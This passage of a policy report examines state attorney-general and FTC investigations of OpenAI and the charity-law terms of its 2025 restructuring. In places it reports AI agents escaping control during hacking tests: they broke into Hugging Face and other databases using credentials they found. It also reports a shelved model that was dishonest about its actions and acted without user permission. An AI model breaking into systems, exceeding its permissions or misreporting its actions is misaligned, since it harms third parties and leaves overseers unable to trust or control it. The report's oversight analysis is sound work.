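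Several of Alabama's requests quote an OpenAI blog post or a Reuters report, so the investigation depended on the kind of tip-off that Kwon and Casper describe. But in requests 11 and 12, the state also asks about *any* other incident in which a model used credentials it found or broke into a system. A regulator can therefore use one public incident to learn about many that the company never disclosed.

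### What California received

The best public evidence of how OpenAI answers a subpoena comes from California. The state announced an investigation in September, served its subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says his office received only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is right, people outside the company had already seen most of what the state received, and almost none of it showed what staff told one another before the break-in.

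OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. SB 53 had not brought the rest to light, probably because so few incidents meet its definitions. The total is of limited use without details, because some of the incidents may have been trivial and others as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI refused to describe them all.

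OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

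If California sues, it gets another chance to obtain the documents, because each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other, question witnesses under oath and ask the judge to settle disputes as they arise. A company that gives an incomplete response to a subpoena may therefore only delay disclosure, though the delay can be valuable if the company releases new models every few months.

### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

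Kentucky sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. By summer, most of the attention had moved to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | Sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm from ChatGPT |
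| 12 June | A coalition of states, through New York | Subpoenaed OpenAI about its treatment of users and its internal policies |
| 3 August | 15 states | Told OpenAI to preserve evidence and stop certain hacking tests |
| 20 August | Alabama | Subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in |
| 30 September | California | Subpoenaed OpenAI about its loss of control over agents |
| 14 October | Eight states | Sued OpenAI separately, in their own courts |
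| 15 October | FTC | Confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 23 October | Texas | Sued OpenAI and Altman |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI over its testing |

The June subpoena may be the widest. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) puts the coalition at 42 states. The subpoena seeks documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, children, older people and internal company policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating. A company can negotiate more easily with a coalition than with 42 states separately, but the coalition is harder to wait out because any member that loses patience can sue on its own.

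Florida did not need to wait for documents before suing OpenAI. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave dangerous advice, encouraged self-harm and drew children into compulsive use. Four of the ten counts fall under the state's consumer protection act. The others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, a claim that someone's conduct harms the community as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the 83-page complaint draws largely on news articles and other public reports. Its sources include magazine interviews with people who had worked with Altman, warnings from former staff, and diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An official can therefore file a lawsuit using information from insiders that is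 already public, though proving the case will take more evidence.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven have Republican attorneys general: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eighth is Arizona. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI's nonprofit origins, its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and its age ratings contributed to a misleading picture. They also raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

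Before Iowa sued, its chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, had asked for approval to hire a private law firm for the OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee. Under this arrangement, the firm's payment depends on how much money the state recovers. This lets a small office take on a company with far more lawyers. It may also encourage the firm to seek money rather than a promise to test models more carefully, since such a promise produces no money from which to pay the firm.

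OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that policy should cover the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. That may help the company on the child safety claims, but it has no bearing on how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

### What the states want from the courts

The relief that the states seek falls under two heads, money and court orders.

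Florida wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It also wants orders to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. The eight states want penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Radar Digital reports in *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) that their demands include up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and limits on testing advanced models. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. It also wants orders to end the alleged violations and any profits made from them.

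Those sums are smaller than SB 53's $1 million maximum, but they can add up to far more, depending on how a court counts violations. If a California judge counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the judge counted a million misled users, it would be $5 billion. Judges often award much less than the maximum, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting each misleading communication about its pelvic implants as a violation. Plaintiffs also won $942 million from Meta this year on consumer protection claims.

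A court order could matter more than any of this. In their August letter, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to "cease and desist" from tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. OpenAI was free to ignore that demand, but the same condition would bind the company if a judge imposed it. An outsider would then be deciding, for the first time, whether a frontier developer could run a particular internal experiment. The order would also have a drawback, because developers use these tests to find out what their models can do to other people's systems.

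### The FTC's study orders and investigative demands

The FTC has two main ways to make AI companies answer questions, and they serve different purposes.

| | Section 6(b) study order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To understand an industry or practice | To investigate a possible violation |
| Suspicion of wrongdoing | Not needed | The reason for the demand |
| What the company provides | Written answers and documents | Documents, written answers and testimony under oath |
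| Usual result | A public report with confidential details removed | A closed file, a settlement or a lawsuit |

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission sent study orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the large investments that linked them. It gave the companies 45 days to respond. The commission asked about the strategic reasons for each deal, what oversight rights investors had, how the partnerships affected decisions about product releases, and what the partners discussed at their regular meetings. Staff published their findings a year later. In September 2025, the commission sent study orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

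A study order can make a company explain its practices even when nobody has accused it of wrongdoing, so it suits subjects like internal deployment, where officials have few leads. The order does not stop the practices the company describes, but the commission can use what it learns in later cases.

The investigation that became public in 2026 is of the other kind. The commission had opened it over the summer. On 30 September it confirmed that it was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later, a spokesperson confirmed that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety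 incidents*, which cites Axios. In consumer protection cases, the FTC's form of subpoena is called a civil investigative demand.

The power to take testimony under oath matters most for insiders. Lawyers can spend weeks polishing a written answer, but an executive questioned in person has to say who approved a test and what warnings came before it, and lying would be a crime. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses, the commission has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, much as a state attorney general has to go to court.

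The FTC's power to punish is weaker, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. Facebook paid no fine when it accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken that order. For an AI company, the main threat from the current investigation is therefore probably a long period of supervision, with serious penalties only if it breaks an order.

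### Is a testing accident an unfair or deceptive practice?

Claims about ChatGPT's advice to teenagers fit consumer protection law fairly easily because OpenAI offers ChatGPT to consumers, but the attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models that no consumer could use.

Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that it would be a "stretch" to apply these laws to a noncommercial internal test that did not directly affect consumers. A creative lawyer could make the argument, he said, but "a wise judge would not accept it". The wording of some statutes supports him. Florida's act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as activities such as advertising, offering and distributing goods or services, and an internal experiment is none of these. Alabama's catch-all clause on misleading or unconscionable conduct also covers only trade or commerce.

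In the same article, Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology suggested that a state could get around this by comparing what OpenAI said publicly about its safety practices with what it did. Under this theory, the deceptive practice is the public statement, which the company made while selling products, and the accident is only evidence that the statement was false. Dong acknowledged that false advertising cases usually concern conventional advertisements, not blog posts, but argued that OpenAI's emphasis on safety is part of its brand.

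California has built much of its case this way. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. To win, he will probably have to persuade a judge that such assurances were likely to mislead the people who heard them. A bank that uses OpenAI's models to write software might well care how the company contains its experiments, but it is less obvious that someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes would.

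The claim that careless testing is itself unfair also has some support. In 2015, a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to sue the hotel group Wyndham over weak computer security, an internal matter that guests didn't see. But in that case, thieves had stolen the card details of Wyndham's own guests. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, and the harm to consumers is less clear. A Hugging Face policy manager said in August that the agents had read no datasets or user records, but Xinhua reported in November that the company's website said they had accessed five customer datasets.

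California's statute makes this easier than most. It forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent *business* practice, and testing a future product is plausibly part of an AI company's business. The state's public nuisance claim requires only interference with rights that many people share, so it does not need a customer. Raul doubted that the Hugging Face incident was a good test of nuisance law because the damage was small. That objection is weaker now than it was in August, because California also alleges attacks on databases of computer code and on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. A court could find those much harder to dismiss as one company's clean-up costs.

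The deception claim looks stronger than the claim that a testing accident is unfair in itself, at least outside California, but courts have not yet settled either. If they accept only the deception claim, a company could protect itself by promising less, much as it can already keep its SB 53 safety framework vague.

A state that wins its case still has to tell the judge what to order. In 2018 another federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to "test models safely" could fail for the same reason, so the states would need to ask for specific measures, such as test machines with no route to the internet or a person who watches the agents at all times. To know which measures would have worked, they need the documents that California says it did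 not get.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks it makes sense for states to investigate under flexible laws, which are most flexible when an attorney general uses them. He also warned against treating these laws as a substitute for specific AI rules, and said that transparency should ideally come before a serious incident.

### When an executive is personally liable

A chief executive is not automatically liable for the company's deception. In FTC cases, federal courts can issue an order against an individual who took part in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it, and many state courts follow the same approach. To make that person pay, the agency generally must also show that they knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it.

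Florida tries to meet this standard in its complaint. It alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and that he pushed out GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without sufficient safety review after OpenAI's scientists had urged precautions. Nine of the ten counts name him, all except fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida's threshold for penalties is also low, because a violation is "willful" if the defendant knew *or should have known* that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Altman therefore could not avoid penalties simply by showing that nobody had told him.

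Altman could also argue that Florida's courts lack jurisdiction over him. He lives in California, and Florida's courts generally do not take jurisdiction over an out-of-state executive for things he did elsewhere only on the company's behalf, with exceptions for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Florida alleges that he directed the harmful conduct at its residents, and a judge may have to decide whether that is enough for jurisdiction before considering what he knew. Texas has also sued him personally, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

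California has not sued any executive by name so far, but its defendants include "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add people later as it learns who they are. To fill them in, a state would need names like those Alabama demanded in its first request, which covered everyone involved in the tests.

The FTC has sometimes put duties on executives personally. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC obtained an order that also bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he runs another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there too. Facebook's 2019 settlement required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy programme, and he risked civil and criminal penalties for false certification.

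An AI version might require a chief executive to certify that the company has reported every loss of control to the regulator. An executive who earns a bonus from an early release and leaves the company to pay the fine would then face a personal risk. Companies can often cover their executives' legal costs, and insurers may pay some settlements, but the executive would have to serve any sentence for a false certificate. Executives would also have a reason to ask the security team, before signing, whether anyone had seen agents passing messages.

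## Attorneys general as supervisors of charities

Attorneys general supervised charities before they enforced consumer protection law. That older role gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in who controls OpenAI. They spent a year reviewing its restructuring and obtained about 20 written commitments without filing a lawsuit.

### Why a state supervises charities

If a company's directors waste its money, the shareholders can sue them or vote them out. A charity has no shareholders. Donors usually lose any claim to their money once they give it, and the people a charity exists to help are often too numerous or too hard to identify to go to court. OpenAI is an extreme case, because its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). State law therefore lets the attorney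 general act for a charity's beneficiaries. Taxpayers also have an interest, since charities pay no tax on most of their income.

Delaware and California both supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco. Delaware law sets its directors' fiduciary duties, and California law covers charitable assets in the state, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere.

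California's main statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The attorney general may investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purpose in its founding documents, and may order anyone with relevant information to testify under oath and produce records. These powers do not depend on anyone having misled a consumer. If the attorney general finds a breach, the office can sue, and a judge can block a transaction, make directors repay money or remove them. In 1977 a California appeals court held that the charity behind Queen of Angels Hospital could not lease the hospital out and spend the rent on clinics, which were also a charitable use, because its founding documents committed it to running a hospital.

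Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries and can sue its directors in the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide business disputes without a jury. The attorney general can also ask that court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, though this is rare.

An attorney general who merely disagrees with a charity's directors will usually lose in court. Judges leave honest, informed decisions to the board, so the attorney general has to show disloyalty, carelessness or a departure from the charity's purpose.

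### Why the restructuring gave both states leverage

When OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit business in 2019, it kept control and capped what investors could earn. By 2024 the company wanted to offer investors ordinary shares. In September of that year, news outlets reported a plan to move control of the business out of the nonprofit.

The nonprofit would have been giving up a valuable asset, control of a company that investors valued at $157 billion. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* describes a letter in which a California official reminded OpenAI that, under its founding documents, its assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose. The states therefore had grounds to ask whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price. They could also ask whether any price was enough, because the nonprofit's purpose concerns how AI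 turns out, and money may be a poor substitute for control.

Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, provided a precedent on price. It moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion.

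Either attorney general could sue to stop the restructuring, though neither could forbid it outright. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A lawsuit could easily have lasted past that deadline, so even a weak case could have cost OpenAI $20 billion. The company therefore had good reason to accept conditions.

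California also stood to lose if OpenAI left. The opening of its agreement with the company mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and the first term keeps the company's headquarters in the state. That term does little for humanity at large. It also suggests a limit on the state's leverage, because an official who wants a company to stay can't push it as hard as they otherwise could.

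### The review from October 2024 to October 2025

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024 in response to the news reports. On 6 December, California's deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin asked OpenAI for its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an explanation of how it would transfer them. He wanted answers by 8 January. The office would not tell The Markup whether it had received answers, because the investigation was still open.

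OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the PBC but had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

Delaware hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. Without its own financial adviser, the state would have had to rely heavily on OpenAI's view of what the nonprofit's stake was worth.

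In May 2025, OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan. The nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and become a large shareholder. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its board made the decision after talks with civic leaders and both states. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. Petitions from former employees and Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI to change the plan, so it is hard to say how much the two offices achieved on their own.

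The states spent the next five months negotiating terms. California's agreement is dated 27 October, and both offices announced the next day that they would not object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the December plan. Part of the comparison covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people.

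| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the whole business | None beyond its shares | Appoints the PBC's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Charitable mission | Comes before profit | Balanced against profit at best | Comes before profit only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion (9–19%) | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
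| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit beyond the powers above |

The right to more shares takes effect only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, slightly more than the nonprofit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

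### What OpenAI promised California

The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) has 28 paragraphs. OpenAI makes nearly all the promises. In return, the attorney general agrees not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

**Control of the board.** The nonprofit holds special "Class N" shares in the PBC. As long as it keeps them, it alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove directors. The PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

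In practice, investors would find it difficult to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes. If each ordinary share has one vote, shareholders other than the nonprofit held 74% of the votes in October 2025. They would have needed nine-tenths of those votes to remove a director, which was impossible without Microsoft.

On most matters, the PBC's directors balance several interests, as in any PBC. But on safety and security, they must ignore what shareholders stand to gain and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

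Suppose releasing a model this month would earn $5 billion, and waiting for another round of tests would lose most of that to a competitor. Under the rule, the directors have to ignore the $5 billion, but they could still argue that an early release would benefit humanity by speeding up medical research. The rule also depends on the directors' reasons, which are hard to prove. A director who is thinking about revenue can talk about medicine at the meeting, and an attorney general would need minutes or private messages to prove the real reason.

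California's terms give the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board the same power to halt releases as Delaware's terms do. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the safety and security actions of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and OpenAI must send the attorney general a copy of that contract. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, cannot join the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

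The committee's full powers are set out in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum quotes the resolution as covering oversight of "model development and deployment", so the committee's role starts well before a product launch. But the memorandum expressly lets the committee halt only releases. The models that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test, and it is unclear whether the committee could have stopped the test.

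Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations", and the PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Nothing in the memorandum specifically requires OpenAI to report a safety incident, so officials may have to know what to ask about.

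**Advance notice.** The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed change and bill the nonprofit for their work. This saves the state money, but the nonprofit pays rather than the company that wants the change.

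**Reliance and disputes.** The attorney general relied "solely" on OpenAI's information and assurances, and agreed not to object provided they were accurate and omitted nothing material. If OpenAI hid something important, the state could still challenge the deal. It would probably struggle to undo a restructuring after outsiders had invested billions, so a claim for money or new conditions seems more realistic. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

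### If OpenAI tried to change its mission

To see how far the memorandum reaches, suppose the PBC's board votes in January 2027 to change the company's mission to "building AGI that benefits our users and investors".

1. The PBC needs written approval from the nonprofit. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so mostly the same people vote twice.
2. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it approves the change. Its notice arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday 8 January, after office hours, and so counts as filed on Monday 11 January. The earliest date for approval is 1 February.
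3. State lawyers notice that OpenAI left out an analysis of how the change would affect safety decisions. An incomplete notice doesn't start the clock. OpenAI sends the analysis on 27 January, which moves the earliest date to 17 February.
4. The attorney general hires an expert in charity law, asks for more documents and tells the nonprofit that the change would betray its purpose.
5. On 17 February, the nonprofit can approve the change anyway.

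The memorandum does not allow the attorney general to veto the change, extend the 21 days after a complete notice or impose a fixed penalty. To stop the change, the state would have to ask a judge for an injunction, preferably before 17 February.

The attorney general's case would depend on how OpenAI had changed the mission. The memorandum requires the PBC's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's, so changing only the PBC's would be a plain breach. Changing both might not be, because the memorandum promises that the nonprofit's mission will stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which arguably covers only the day of the restructuring. The attorney general would then have to rely on general charity law and cases like Queen of Angels. That should be enough to defeat a mission that mentions investors, but a smaller change would be harder to challenge.

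Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI removed all mention of safety from its mission statement when it restructured. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI compliant on this point because it found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. Both can be right, because the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI can describe that mission differently in other documents without giving notice.

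The notice requirement means the attorney general learns of the change before it happens. The attorney general can then threaten to sue. The delay and publicity of a lawsuit would hurt OpenAI most when it needs investors' confidence, such as during the stock market listing expected in 2027. But a listing that did not change the Class N shares or their powers might not require notice.

### How Delaware's conditions differ

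Delaware set out its terms in a Statement of No Objection. Most of them match California's, including the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and the yearly public report. Delaware did not ask OpenAI to stay in California, so the state gets notice of three kinds of change instead of four.

The two states also worded one promise about the nonprofit's board differently. Delaware required at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California required that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. A director appointed later would then meet Delaware's requirement but not California's, though a court would probably not insist on that reading.

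Delaware's role matters most in a dispute over directors' duties, because Delaware law governs those duties and Delaware judges know that law best. Having two elected attorneys general as supervisors also protects against neglect, because if one loses interest in OpenAI or loses office, the other can still act. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings's warning after the deal that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

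### Did the states get enough?

Many critics doubted that the nonprofit would really control anything. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*) that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest", since the same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. She belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to an independent charity, as happened with Blue Cross.

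Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The one obvious exception is the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in November 2023, but most of the company's employees threatened to quit and he was back within a week. The episode supports Weissman's broader point, because the board had the legal power to remove its chief executive but could not keep him out.

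The memorandum also does not define "safety and security". Directors might say that lobbying against an AI safety law or signing a military contract falls outside the term, and then weigh profit as usual. The PBC's board also decides for itself which of its members are independent. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The nonprofit's right to more shares may also bias it towards speed, because the right pays out only if OpenAI becomes far more valuable.

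The Class N shares are perhaps the biggest weakness. The nonprofit can appoint directors and veto charter changes only as long as it holds them, and under the memorandum its own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get 21 days' notice. If the directors gave the shares away for nothing, a court would very likely find a breach of duty. If they sold the shares for $50 billion, with a banker's opinion that the price was fair, the state would have a much harder case.

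The two offices defended the deal as a large improvement. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the concessions ensure that OpenAI uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritises safety. Jennings said a long negotiation had secured "primacy for safety and security". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, though he wanted to see who would sit on it.

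The offices are clearly right when the comparison is with the December 2024 plan, which would have left them with almost no power over the PBC through charity law. Even Not For Private Gain, which thinks the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's mission, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan. Written promises are also easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

The December plan may not be the right comparison. The states might have won in court and kept the old structure, or obtained an independent charity on the Blue Cross model. They might also have lost and got nothing.

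### The promises after one year

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to seat a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY in July. Both men joined the company's board as well as the nonprofit's, so neither appointment met the requirement. Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers.

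On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano only to the nonprofit's board. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the "bare minimum" because nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards.

But Christiano was a risky choice for the company. He helped develop a widely used method of training AI models on human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and later founded a research centre that studies whether models could threaten their makers. He also joined the safety committee, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

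The first public report on the mission was due at about the same time. Not For Private Gain found none in early September, and none appears to have been published by early December. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" means once per calendar year, which would give it until 31 December. The memorandum sets no penalty for a late report, so the attorneys general would first have to decide whether to object.

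It is also unclear whether the nonprofit has enough people to supervise a company of thousands. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The PBC must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. The nonprofit may not have asked for much. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit final authority over safety.

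Lack of money does not prevent OpenAI's nonprofit from hiring a few full-time safety experts. Its holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, though the comparison is a little unfair because it received its enlarged stake only in late October. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

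Insiders' business interests have also drawn complaints. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* values the contract at $20 billion and says that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. Charity law has strict rules against insiders profiting from a charity's dealings. But those rules apply less directly here because Cerebras contracted with the for-profit company, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that the nonprofit had failed to supervise the company.

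Neither state appears to have gone to court to enforce the 2025 terms. California's November 2026 lawsuit relied on other laws, including consumer protection law, which, unlike the memorandum, provides a set penalty for each violation.

### Has the safety committee used its power?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain counts this as compliance with the promise that the committee can halt releases. But the group's account does not identify the models or give dates, so the delays may have come before the 2025 agreement. A company can also accept a delay more easily than a permanent halt.

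The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is unknown. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the problem and resumed testing three days later.

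Not For Private Gain therefore lists the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant". That is a fair warning, but the known facts do not establish a breach. The rule covers directors' decisions, and the decisions known so far came from staff. If the warning signs never reached the board, that failure may be more serious than a director thinking about profit.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more often dishonest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without the user's permission or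 used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

This is the sort of release the committee has the power to stop, but no known public record shows that it did. News reports attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The committee may have been involved privately, or staff may have acted first because they expected it to refuse. The decision may also have had nothing to do with the committee, since OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after a summer of incidents. Either attorney general could ask at the next quarterly meeting whether the committee played a role, but the public might never hear the answer.

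### Companies that never held charitable assets

Attorneys general can use their charity powers over OpenAI because its founders chose to start it as a nonprofit in 2015. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, since it began in 2021. Google, Meta and xAI are also for-profit companies, and none of the four has a parent charity whose assets an attorney general must protect.

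*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic side by side, and all three promise to benefit humanity. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the company is serving the public, which is broadly what the two states told OpenAI to do. But an attorney general cannot use charity law to make Anthropic keep its promise. If the directors of a public benefit corporation neglect its public purpose, it is mainly up to shareholders to sue.

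The two attorneys general could not have demanded a safety committee from Anthropic in 2025, no matter how worried they were about its models. They are also unlikely to have that power over a new company. Founders of AI developers can now see that OpenAI's nonprofit origins led to a year of negotiations and continuing supervision by two states, and they can avoid both by starting as an ordinary corporation or a PBC.

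## Export controls, government contracts and testing agreements

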